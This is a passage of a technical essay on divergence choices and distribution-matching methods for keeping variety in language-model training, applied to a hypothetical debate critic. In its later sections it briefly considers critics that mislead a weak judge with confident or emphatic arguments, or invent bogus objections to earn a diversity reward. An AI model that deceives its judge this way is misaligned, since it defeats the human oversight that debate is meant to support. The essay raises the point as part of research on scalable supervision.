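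In the debater's first round, 60% of the samples cite evidence and have a weight of 0.56 each, while 10% are emphatic and have a weight of 3.33 each. Frequency times weight is one third for every style, so on average the policy trains on an evenly balanced set of arguments. If the policy later overshoots and uses emphasis 40% of the time, the weight of an emphatic argument drops to 0.83 once that policy becomes the source of samples. The weights of the other styles rise above 1, and together these changes pull the policy back, a correction that plain reward training lacks.

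### GDC's results with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In 17 of their tests, every output had to contain a particular word, contain a word from a topic list, or satisfy a classifier, such as one for very positive text. Plain reward training satisfied these constraints quickly, but the writing degenerated into phrases like "performance performance performance". Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty satisfied them slightly more often than GDC, but with less diversity and much less stability.

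In the test for very positive text, each trained model generated 10,000 samples. The model trained with a KL penalty produced one sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times. Each GDC sample listed in the paper appeared only once. Because the reward was 1 or 0, the optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the successful texts in the same relative proportions as in the reference model, GPT-2. GPT-2 surely does not produce the journalism sentence in nearly half of its very positive texts, so the repetition must have come from training or the limits of the model rather than from the target.

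Another baseline used the unnormalised probability from GDC's target as its reward, and it produced the journalism sentence in all 10,000 samples. Maximising the average of this reward favours the single most probable text, whereas matching the target distribution produces each text in proportion to its probability.

For constraints on proportions, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 model that they had first fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They ran one experiment on gender and another with four simultaneous requests about professions:

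| Biographies of | Requested | Before training | After GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Artists | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Scientists | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business people | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Athletes | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

(The running text gives slightly different figures, including 35.6% for women.) All the shares moved in the right direction, but the ones that had to grow most fell furthest short. Requests that mixed the two types of constraint also fell short. When the model was supposed to write only about scientists, half of them women, 74.7% of its biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The debater needs emphasis to grow 3.3-fold, compared with nearly 7-fold for women, so one might hope for a closer match, though setting a balanced target did not guarantee a balanced model in these experiments.

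### Choosing a different divergence

DPG minimises forward KL. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extends it to every f-divergence. With the resulting method, f-DPG, researchers can keep the target fixed and change only the divergence, which comparing GDC with ordinary reward training does not allow.

An f-divergence comes from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. When the target gives every text some probability, the definition is

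$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)$$

The function $f(t) = t \log t$ gives reverse KL, and $f(t) = -\log t$ gives forward KL. Differentiating the sum with respect to θ cancels the factor $p(y)$ and leaves $\sum_y f'(\pi_\theta(y)/p(y))\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, this becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

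$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Go and colleagues prove that the result also holds when the target assigns some texts zero probability. The gradient has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward is replaced by $-f'(\pi_\theta(y)/p(y))$, which they call a *pseudo-reward* and which changes with the policy. Even forward KL, which is defined as an average over the target, can be minimised using only samples from the policy.

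The pseudo-rewards depend only on the ratio $u = p(y)/\pi(y)$, which is large when the policy produces a text too rarely and small when it produces the text too often. Each pseudo-reward in the table below includes an added constant that makes it zero at $u = 1$ (for total variation, the jump occurs there). Adding a constant does not change the average gradient.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | u = 0.001 | u = 0.1 | u = 10 | u = 1,000 |
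|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 9 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −6.9 | −2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.7 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under reverse KL, the penalty for a text grows without limit as the target's probability for it approaches zero. Under forward KL, the penalty never exceeds 1, but the reward can be enormous for a text that the policy makes much less likely than the target does. Jensen-Shannon, which compares both distributions with their average, limits the penalty, and its reward grows only logarithmically. Under total variation, the reward or penalty depends only on whether the policy or the target gives the text the higher probability.

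These differences matter most when a style has nearly disappeared. Suppose the debater uses emphasis in 0.1% of its arguments and splits the rest two to one between evidence and logic, while the target gives each style one third. An emphatic argument then has a ratio of about 333. Its pseudo-reward is 332 under forward KL, 5.8 under reverse KL, 5.1 under Jensen-Shannon and 0.5 under total variation. On average, forward KL gives the strongest push to recover emphasis. But a batch of 16 arguments rarely contains an emphatic one, so the push comes in rare, very large updates. The standard deviation of the pseudo-reward is about 10.5 for forward KL and 0.4 for reverse KL. A divergence that looks best in theory for preserving variety can therefore be hard to minimise with a realistic number of samples.

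Total variation has the opposite problem. When the policy is near the target, a tiny change in the ratio flips the pseudo-reward from −0.5 to 0.5, so the updates stay noisy.

With the reward-tilted target $G$, the reverse KL version of f-DPG is standard RLHF.

### The f-DPG experiments

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, most of which used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Some tasks required positive sentiment, a particular word or balanced proportions. Others required summaries, written by another early language model called T5, that named only people and places found in the source. Others required code that compiles. The rarest required word, "Wikileaks", occurred in about 8 of every million texts before training. Go and colleagues measured alignment by the average value of the desired feature and diversity by entropy per token. They also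 estimated all four divergences from the target, whichever one the policy was minimising.

On the sentiment task, reverse KL training reached the lowest reverse KL, as one would expect of the method that optimizes it. It also produced the most positive text, but it had low entropy and failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other methods reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

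On the required-word tasks, forward KL training ended up further from the target than training with Jensen-Shannon, total variation or, where it was usable, reverse KL, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance by forward KL. They suspect that noisy pseudo-rewards are the cause, though forward KL training still lagged when a larger batch reduced the noise. Reverse KL tended to give lower token-level entropy on these tasks, but the generated sentences showed no significant difference in diversity, so lower entropy doesn't always mean less variety that a reader would notice.

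The tasks about proportions gave yet another ranking. Go and colleagues trained the biography model to write only about science, with women in half of the texts. Reverse KL came closest to the target, apparently with some loss of entropy, and forward KL was again the worst. In another task, the model continued prompts about Muslims, and a classifier scored how favourably the text described them. Averaged over the methods, training raised the average score from 68% to 80% of the score for Christians. Total variation did poorly here because the model started close to the target, where that pseudo-reward is noisiest.

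No divergence was best everywhere. When Go and colleagues plotted alignment against diversity, reverse KL was at one extreme, with high alignment and low diversity, and forward KL was at the other. No other method ever beat Jensen-Shannon on both measures, and they recommend it as the default. On the sentiment task, the methods ranked broadly the same up to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, so the claim that the pattern will extend to much larger models is an extrapolation.

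Go and colleagues also tested a target that was a model with the same architecture as the policy, so the policy could in principle match it exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at the start, and stopping the run then would have left a collapsed model. Entropy later recovered as the policy covered the rest of the target, as the theory allows.

The recovery is not guaranteed. In a tiny model of three-token sequences, Dymetman found that exact gradient ascent on reward minus a KL penalty still collapsed when β was small, even though the policy had enough capacity to match the target. The steep reward gradient early in training led the policy to a narrow solution.

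### When the policy cannot match the target

Later work from the same research group explains part of the gap between the requested distribution and the trained model. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that models that generate one token at a time cannot, in general, match a target made by filtering out failing texts. It therefore trains the policy with DPG and then discards any generated texts that fail. The smaller the forward KL from the target to the policy, the fewer texts are discarded. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) samples from a GDC target without training a new policy, but needs more computation for each text.

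Dymetman's main toy example shows how much the choice of divergence matters when the policy cannot match the target exactly. A sequence of three tokens is valid if the first and last are the same, but the policy cannot see the first token when it chooses the last. The target covers nine valid sequences. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy that training found produced one sequence 97% of the time. The policy closest to the target in forward KL kept much more variety, but only about 39% of its outputs were valid, up from 35% before training. Dymetman presents this as a failure of the KL-penalised objective, but few people would accept a model that fails about 61% of the time either. A mixture of the two aims seems more useful than either extreme.

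Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, offer such a mixture. Their α-DPG uses a single setting, α, to move from forward KL at α = 0 towards reverse KL at α = 1. Its pseudo-reward is

$$\frac{u^{1-\alpha} - 1}{1-\alpha}$$

which equals $u - 1$ at the forward end and approaches $\log u$ at the reverse end. They applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters that writes formal mathematical proofs, where low values of α favoured breadth and high values favoured success on the first attempt. Without a limit on the pseudo-reward, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. They therefore dropped the constant $1/(1-\alpha)$ and capped the remaining quantity at 10. For the debater that had almost lost emphasis, the cap would cut the forward KL push from 332 to 10. Training would be steadier but would recover the lost style more slowly.

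### Normalisation and rare samples

The constant $Z$ is another source of trouble. Forward KL can do without it, because a wrong value only changes the size of the training step, and under reverse KL a wrong value adds the same amount to every pseudo-reward, which has no effect on the average gradient. Jensen-Shannon and total variation need the actual ratio between target and policy, so the divergence that Go and colleagues recommend also depends on a good estimate of $Z$. They obtain one from the policy's own samples:

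$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(y)}}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in any one batch. For the debater with 0.1% emphasis, $Z$ is 1, but a batch of 16 without an emphatic argument gives an estimate of about 0.67, and the rare batch with one gives about 21. Averaging over many training steps helps when there is one target for all outputs. If every question has its own target, it also has its own $Z$, and there are far fewer samples for each. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate $Z$ for each problem from the answers sampled in that step and never let it fall below 0.0001, since the raw estimate would be zero on a problem where every sampled answer is wrong.

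Rare features also make λ hard to fit. The word "amusing" appears in about 6 of every 100,000 GPT-2 texts, so one would expect only one example in nearly 17,000 samples. A style that the reference model hardly ever uses would pose the same problem, though emphasis, at 10%, does not. Having many constraints at once also makes fitting difficult, and in Smith and colleagues' simulations, fitting λ from samples failed above 30 constraints. Their alternative penalises the squared gap between the actual and desired averages, which does not require fitting λ, and it handled up to 1,000 constraints in the same simulations.

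*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, avoids both $Z$ and λ by counting. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, sorts them into categories and compares the observed shares with the requested ones. Suppose a group of 16 arguments has ten from evidence, five from logic and one emphatic, and the requested shares are equal thirds. The forward KL reward is $0.333/0.0625 - 1 \approx 4.3$ for the emphatic argument and about −0.47 for each argument from evidence. The corresponding reverse KL rewards are 1.7 and −0.63. A correctness reward can be added to either version.

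A style missing from the group receives no reward, so counting cannot bring back one the policy never samples. Kulkarni and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning so that the policy can sample every category. They list styles among the possible uses, but the categories in their mathematics and programming experiments were the natural or programming languages of the solutions. When the target shares were unequal, the KL and Jensen-Shannon rewards came closer to them than a reward based on squared differences did.

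### Classifying styles and choosing proportions

GDC controls only what its classifier detects, and a program can distinguish Python from Java far more reliably than an emphatic argument from a well-evidenced one. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of emphatic arguments but also labels 5% of the others as emphatic, and that 14% of the reference model's arguments get the label. About a third of those labelled arguments are not emphatic. GDC preserves the relative probabilities of arguments with the same label, so if the target is for a third of arguments to have the emphatic label, only about 23% will be emphatic, even if the policy matches the target perfectly.

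Someone must also decide which proportions to request. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) instead takes the desired averages from data, by training the model to match the average features of real continuations in each context. Developers could similarly train a debater to match the mixture of styles in good human debates, if a suitable collection exists. Kruszewski and colleagues encourage developers to disclose their choice of target, arguing that this helps hold them accountable.

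There is little reason to think equal thirds is the best target for debate, though it is easy to specify. If the judge accepts emphatic arguments more often because they are hard to resist, tripling their share exposes it to more misleading arguments. One could combine the proportions with the judge's reward, so that the reward favours the stronger arguments within each style but cannot change how often each style appears. That would stop a slight bias towards emphasis from crowding out the other styles, but it would also stop the debater from abandoning a style that the judge rightly finds useless.

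The request must also specify whether it applies to each question or to all questions together. Kulkarni and colleagues apply their target to the answers for one prompt, which promotes diversity within each question. A single λ fitted over many questions guarantees only the overall shares, so a debater could still use almost only evidence on history questions and almost only logic on mathematics questions. That might be sensible, since emphatic appeals rarely improve a geometry proof.

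Balancing styles would still not ensure varied counterarguments. Within each style, GDC keeps the reference model's proportions, including how often it makes each point. If the reference model nearly always objects that the sorting program crashes on an empty list, the trained critic may make that objection with evidence, with stepwise logic and with emphasis, a third of the time each. One could add features for the points themselves, but someone would then have to know the possible objections before the debate, when the critic is supposed to find them.

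## Experiments that compare divergences in language-model training

The f-DPG experiments used small models from before current reinforcement learning methods became common. Since 2025, researchers have tried alternatives to the usual reverse KL penalty on models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. One of these experiments measures style directly, but in database queries rather than arguments.

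### Five styles of solving an SQL problem

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, built a language model that answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries, using five different answer styles. They trained it with reinforcement learning, sampled 32 answers to each question and classified each answer's style by its opening words. They put answers that mixed several openings in a sixth category. Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, it gave most of its answers in a single style, whereas with forward KL it kept much more of its range.

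This is within-question diversity, since the five styles are different ways of answering the same query, much as a debater can make one point in several ways. The opening words are a shallow sign of style because they show little about how the answer continues.

Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL forces a policy towards a single solution, but the theory of KL-penalised training doesn't support that. If the styles start out even and earn equal rewards, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty keeps them even. Uneven starting shares are also unlikely to explain the result. A style with a 5% share would be missing from about one in five sets of 32 answers, so a model that regularly shows all five styles cannot have relied almost entirely on one of them.

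Perhaps some styles led to correct queries more often than others. Suppose the model uses each of five styles 20% of the time, and its queries are correct 60% of the time in the first style and 50% in the other four. A correct query earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 0.01, the weight that Li and colleagues use in their main experiments, the best policy drops the wrong queries and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. The first style's share rises only to $0.6/(0.6 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 23\%$, which is far from collapse.

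But that policy never writes a wrong query, which no real model achieves. A model can learn which words to open with far more easily than it can learn to write flawless SQL. A policy at the opposite extreme can choose its opening but can't improve the query that follows, so the average reward for each style is its accuracy. If the first style is more accurate than the others by 0.1, a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.01 makes it $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as each of them. A forward KL penalty with the same weight would leave the first style at 92% and the others at about 2% each. A set of 32 samples would almost always contain a single style under reverse KL and about three under forward KL, which resembles what Li and colleagues found.

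Training could produce the same collapse even if every style were equally accurate, because an answer that becomes more common by chance can drift towards becoming more common still. Li and colleagues do not report the accuracy of each style, so either explanation is possible. Repeated runs would help to separate them, because drift should lead to different styles in different runs, while a difference in accuracy should lead to the same style each time. They also report no run without a KL penalty, so reverse KL may have caused the collapse or only failed to prevent it.

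### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li and colleagues changed more than the direction of the KL in their main experiments. Their reverse KL run applies the penalty to every training question, using answers sampled from the policy. Their forward KL method, DPH-F, first has the original model answer each question eight times. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the questions with at least six correct answers form a "near-perfect" set, about a quarter of the total. DPH-F saves a correct answer to each question in this set. During training, it raises the probability of the saved answers and gives no reward for new ones. On the harder questions, it maximises reward with no KL penalty.

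Raising the probability of texts the original model wrote is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe it as rehearsal, in which the model keeps training on what it could already do.

They trained the Llama model on the SQL dataset Bird, then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset, Spider, and on mathematics, where it had no further training. *Pass@16* is the share of questions for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts per problem. GRPO and its variant DAPO had no KL penalty here. DPH-JS is a version of the rehearsal method that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

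| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL (DPH-F) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon (DPH-JS) | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL did as well as forward KL and left the model able to reach more correct answers than either method without a penalty. This contradicts the paper's claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of variety, at least on the kind of question used in training. But forward KL preserved more of the model's ability on Spider than reverse KL did, and it preserved nearly all of the model's ability in mathematics, where reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

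Pass@16 is also an indirect measure of variety. It falls both when a model repeats the same wrong answer 16 times and when the model forgets how to solve the problem, so the mathematics results may reflect forgetting more than a loss of variety.

A cleaner comparison appears among the runs that all used the rehearsal set-up and differed only in the divergence. They use an α-divergence, in which α = 1 is forward KL and α = 0 is reverse KL (the opposite of the convention in α-DPG). Let $v = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for a saved answer $y$. Differentiating the formula that Li and colleagues give shows how hard training pushes to make that answer more likely:

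$$\text{push} = \frac{v^{1-\alpha} - v}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the policy has nearly abandoned the answer, so that $v = 0.001$. The table shows the push beside the scores after training.

| α | Push at v = 0.001 | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1 | 71.6 | 85.7 |

The closer the divergence is to forward KL, the more strongly training pushes the model to recover a forgotten answer, and the higher the scores. The strength of the rehearsal also matters. When Li and colleagues kept Jensen-Shannon and raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.2, Pass@16 rose from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider, about as much as they gained by moving from α = 0.2 to forward KL.

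The source of the samples may matter even more. f-DPG trains on samples from the current policy, so a style that the policy has almost stopped producing can return only through rare, very large updates. DPH-F trains on samples saved before the policy changed. If a style made up a fifth of those samples, it still does after the policy has stopped producing it, and every pass through the data pushes the policy to bring it back. This probably explains how forward KL preserved the SQL styles, if that experiment used the same set-up as the main ones.

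Li and colleagues tried DPH-JS with every question in both the rehearsal set and the reward set. Pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, higher than the original model's, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's. They also tried rehearsing only the 8% of questions that the original model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. DPH-JS still beat GRPO and DAPO on every SQL measure, so a fairly small rehearsal set can preserve much of the original model's ability.

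### Reverse KL in mathematics

Reverse KL did better in mathematics than its average score suggests. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and gave it between 8 and 64 attempts per problem on seven tests. The average score was 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL. The gap comes entirely from two American competitions, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, each with 30 problems. Forward KL solved two more problems in one and three more in the other. On the other five tests, each divergence won twice, they tied once, and the differences cancel out exactly. A lead of five problems is weak evidence for a general rule about divergences.

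Preserving variety did not raise the average accuracy of single attempts, which was 41.4% with forward KL, 40.6% with reverse KL and 41.7% with DAPO, without a KL penalty.

The results with Llama favour forward KL more clearly. It matched or beat reverse KL on all seven tests, averaging 54.4% against 49.6%. But the original Llama model scored 55.1%, so forward KL mainly prevented losses. Li and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning improved this model very little in mathematics. Forward KL seems to help most when training risks damaging skills the model already has, and less when the model is still improving on the task it is being trained for.

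### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the divergence alone and change the rewards instead. Their algorithm, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), makes all sufficiently good answers equally probable in the target. The designer first sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm looks at the answers that reach the threshold and selects the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This answer is the *anchor*, $z$. Every good answer $y$ then receives a new reward:

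$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards, and training continues as before.

The added term is a bonus for answers that the reference model rarely gives, and under reverse KL it exactly cancels the difference in the reference model's probabilities. In the earlier example, two correct solutions to one problem have reference shares of 15% and 1%. With β = 0.01, the common solution keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one receives $1 + 0.01 \ln 15 \approx 1.027$, which makes them equally likely at the optimum.

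With a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the debater from the earlier sections would get new rewards of 0.60 for evidence, 0.67 for logic and 0.78 for emphasis. The judge's actual reward for emphasis, 0.70, no longer matters once it has passed the threshold. If each style were a single text, the optimal policy would use each a third of the time.

MARA evens out probability across individual texts, and a real style contains many texts. If there are ten times as many acceptable emphatic arguments as acceptable arguments from evidence, the emphatic ones get ten times the total probability. Longer texts usually have lower probability and so get a larger bonus, which could reward padding in a debate. For example, 300 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 raise an argument's bonus by 0.15 at β = 0.001.

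GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with several values of β and several random seeds. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was also more likely before training. With MARA, in many runs the model learned to give both numbers almost equally often while still getting the format right. Switching the ordinary penalty from reverse to forward KL did not solve the problem, and MARA increased variety under both.

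The target cannot explain all of these collapses. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's preference for 1, so a run that ended on 2 must have got there because of its training path. But the target probably mattered too. If 90% of the policy's answers are 1, then at β = 0.01 the reward and penalty under MARA together favour answering 2 over 1 by $0.01 \ln 9 \approx 0.022$. An ordinary penalty pulls just as hard, but towards the reference model's proportions. MARA changed where the policy was pulled without strengthening the pull, and this was enough to prevent collapse in many runs.

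The second test was closer to ordinary writing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, using another model to score the answers. They then generated ten answers per prompt for a set of prompts that invite varied replies. *Distinct answers* estimates how many of the ten differ in substance. *Semantic diversity* is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. RLOO is closely related to GRPO.

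| Model | Quality on new prompts | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL produced the most distinct answers and the highest quality. But the standard error of each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so its leads of 0.61 over the base model and 0.48 over MARA with reverse KL are suggestive at best. No run combined forward KL with ordinary rewards, so the table can't separate the effect of the divergence from that of MARA.

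The three measures of variety give conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning increases diversity. Every trained model varied its wording more than the base model did, but its answers became more similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings. GRPO and RLOO left the number of distinct answers almost unchanged.

A drug-design test is consistent with the concern that MARA evens out probability across individual texts more than across kinds of text. A model that writes molecules as strings of characters found slightly more high-scoring molecules with MARA than without it, 6,834 against 6,569 in one task. MARA did no better on a count of structurally different groups of molecules, with 59 groups against 67 without it.

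### Matching a target within each group

Another team, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, bring forward KL into GRPO by working only with the answers already sampled. Their method, DMPO, takes a group of $G$ answers to one question and assigns each a desired share based on its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

α is a temperature, unrelated to the α of the α-divergence. DMPO then calculates a second set of shares from the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer. The training loss is GRPO's usual loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between the two sets of shares. DMPO uses this penalty instead of forward KL, the natural choice, because forward KL can produce very large updates.

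The substitution makes DMPO only loosely related to forward KL. Like GRPO, DMPO does not reinforce a style that is missing from the group, whereas DPH-F would still have its saved examples of that style.

Because DMPO averages over tokens, a perfect match would also make it extremely sensitive to small differences in reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* claims that a perfect match makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, but DMPO matches the probability per token. Suppose two 200-token answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with α = 1. Their average log-probabilities must then differ by 0.1 per token, so their full log-probabilities differ by 20, and the better answer is about 485 million times as likely as the other. Answers with the same reward and length do become equally likely, so DMPO balances ties, as MARA does.

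The experiments used problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are good. The quality score compares each solution with a conventional solver's and gives invalid solutions zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, received the problems as images. Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on mathematics. The comparison includes FlowRL, a method by Zhu and colleagues.

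| Method | Valid solutions (%) | Solution quality (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

DMPO solved the problems better, but none of these columns measures variety. A model that repeated one excellent route would also score very well. The paper infers from the improved solutions that DMPO explored more, which is plausible, though its policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's. The paper's test of different loss functions doesn't include forward KL. The test also appears to mix benchmarks, since the 43.9% listed for squared error matches DMPO's score elsewhere on text problems, while the GRPO score beside it comes from the image problems.

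FlowRL pairs reverse KL with a target that is meant to be varied. It borrows from GFlowNets, which are models trained to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, FlowRL learns an estimate of the constant $Z$, uses it to define a target in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and minimises the reverse KL from the policy to that target. The paper argues that FlowRL is still prone to collapse because reverse KL is mode-seeking. If the policy is flexible enough to match the target, though, reverse KL is lowest only when it does, so the objection can only be about training.

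In this comparison, FlowRL scored slightly higher than GRPO on the image problems and lower in mathematics. The scores come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may have tuned FlowRL less carefully than their own. The scores also measure success, so they do not show whether FlowRL's answers were more varied.

### Asking for different answers by number

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) keeps the standard reverse KL penalty and gets more variety by rewarding it directly. Its method, MoDA, adds a line to the model's instructions that assigns it a numbered role, such as role 3. The roles have no descriptions. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six roles, and each answer's reward has this form:

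$$r_i = \text{quality}_i + \lambda \, g_i \, \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2} + \text{penalties}_i$$

where $e_i$ is the answer's embedding and λ sets the weight of the diversity reward. The minimum picks out the most similar of the other five answers, so one eccentric answer cannot earn a diversity reward for five identical ones. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

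The threshold depends on the prompt. MoDA scores five of the original model's answers to the prompt and sets the threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. If the scores range from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5. An answer somewhat worse than the original model's average can therefore earn a reward for being different.

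On Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.48. Without a role in the instructions, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% before training to 73.2% after. MoDA's semantic diversity was 77% higher than that of the original model given the same role instructions, so assigning roles without training was not enough to match it. Training on quality alone lowered diversity, and training on diversity alone ruined the quality of answers given in roles.

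The gains varied a lot between tasks. When the model had to propose a future scientific paper based on a list of earlier ones, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. With extended reasoning, the distance on one creative benchmark rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the gate did not fully prevent a loss of quality.

One of the paper's examples shows what embedding distance can miss. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), and a thriller such as *The Night Fire* is a doubtful answer to the question.

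*Forty Shades of Blue* shows that variety can increase greatly under a reverse KL penalty when the model is rewarded for it. The paper doesn't compare reverse KL with forward KL, so it cannot show which is better.

### From SQL and creative writing to persuasion

None of these experiments trained a model to persuade a judge. An SQL checker scores only the result of running the query, so a style of explanation is rewarded only if it leads to better queries. A judge reads the explanation itself, so emphatic wording can earn the reward directly. Training a model to persuade could therefore collapse its variety of styles in a way that training on the SQL task would not.

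Pass@16 is also a useful measure only when something can pick out the one correct answer among 16. In mathematics and SQL, automatic tests do this. In a debate, the judge would have to recognise the one sound objection among 16, and a weak judge might choose the one stated most confidently instead. A critic with a higher Pass@16 has more good objections available, but this improves supervision only if the critic presents them and the judge can tell them from bad ones.

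Rehearsal would have a similar problem. DPH-F saves answers that a program has confirmed are correct. If the only check on an argument is the judge's approval, a critic that misleads the judge six times out of eight would count as near-perfect, and training would preserve its misleading arguments along with the good ones.

Creative tasks are easier still, because nearly every different answer is acceptable, as with forty names for shades of blue. A sorting program with two bugs doesn't give a critic forty good objections to make, so a reward for difference would push the critic to invent some, unless the quality gate could distinguish real bugs from imaginary ones. In debate, the judge would have to be that gate, but debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

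The SQL-styles experiment could be adapted to debate fairly directly. Researchers could start with a critic that uses several styles, then train separate copies of it on the same questions with a reverse KL penalty, a forward KL penalty and no penalty. They would need to record how often the judge accepts each style and how often the objections are correct, because they could not tell from the share of each style alone whether the critic had dropped a useless style or a valuable one.

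## Measurements of sameness in model-written arguments

Researchers have also measured variety in arguments directly, by comparing essays from fully trained models with essays by people. These comparisons show how alike the models' arguments are, but they reveal much less about which part of training made them alike.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses two archives of essays for which editors had invited several people to answer each question. The New York Times supplied 1,039 short essays on 195 questions, and the magazine Boston Review supplied 448 longer ones on 61. Models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) then wrote 23,381 essays on these questions. Another language model extracted each essay's arguments and judged, pair by pair, whether they substantially overlapped.

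Their *unique rate* is the share of arguments that nobody else in the group made. A larger group has more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate the share expected in random samples of $m$ arguments. If the group $G$ has $|G|$ arguments and argument $i$ has $d_i$ matches, then

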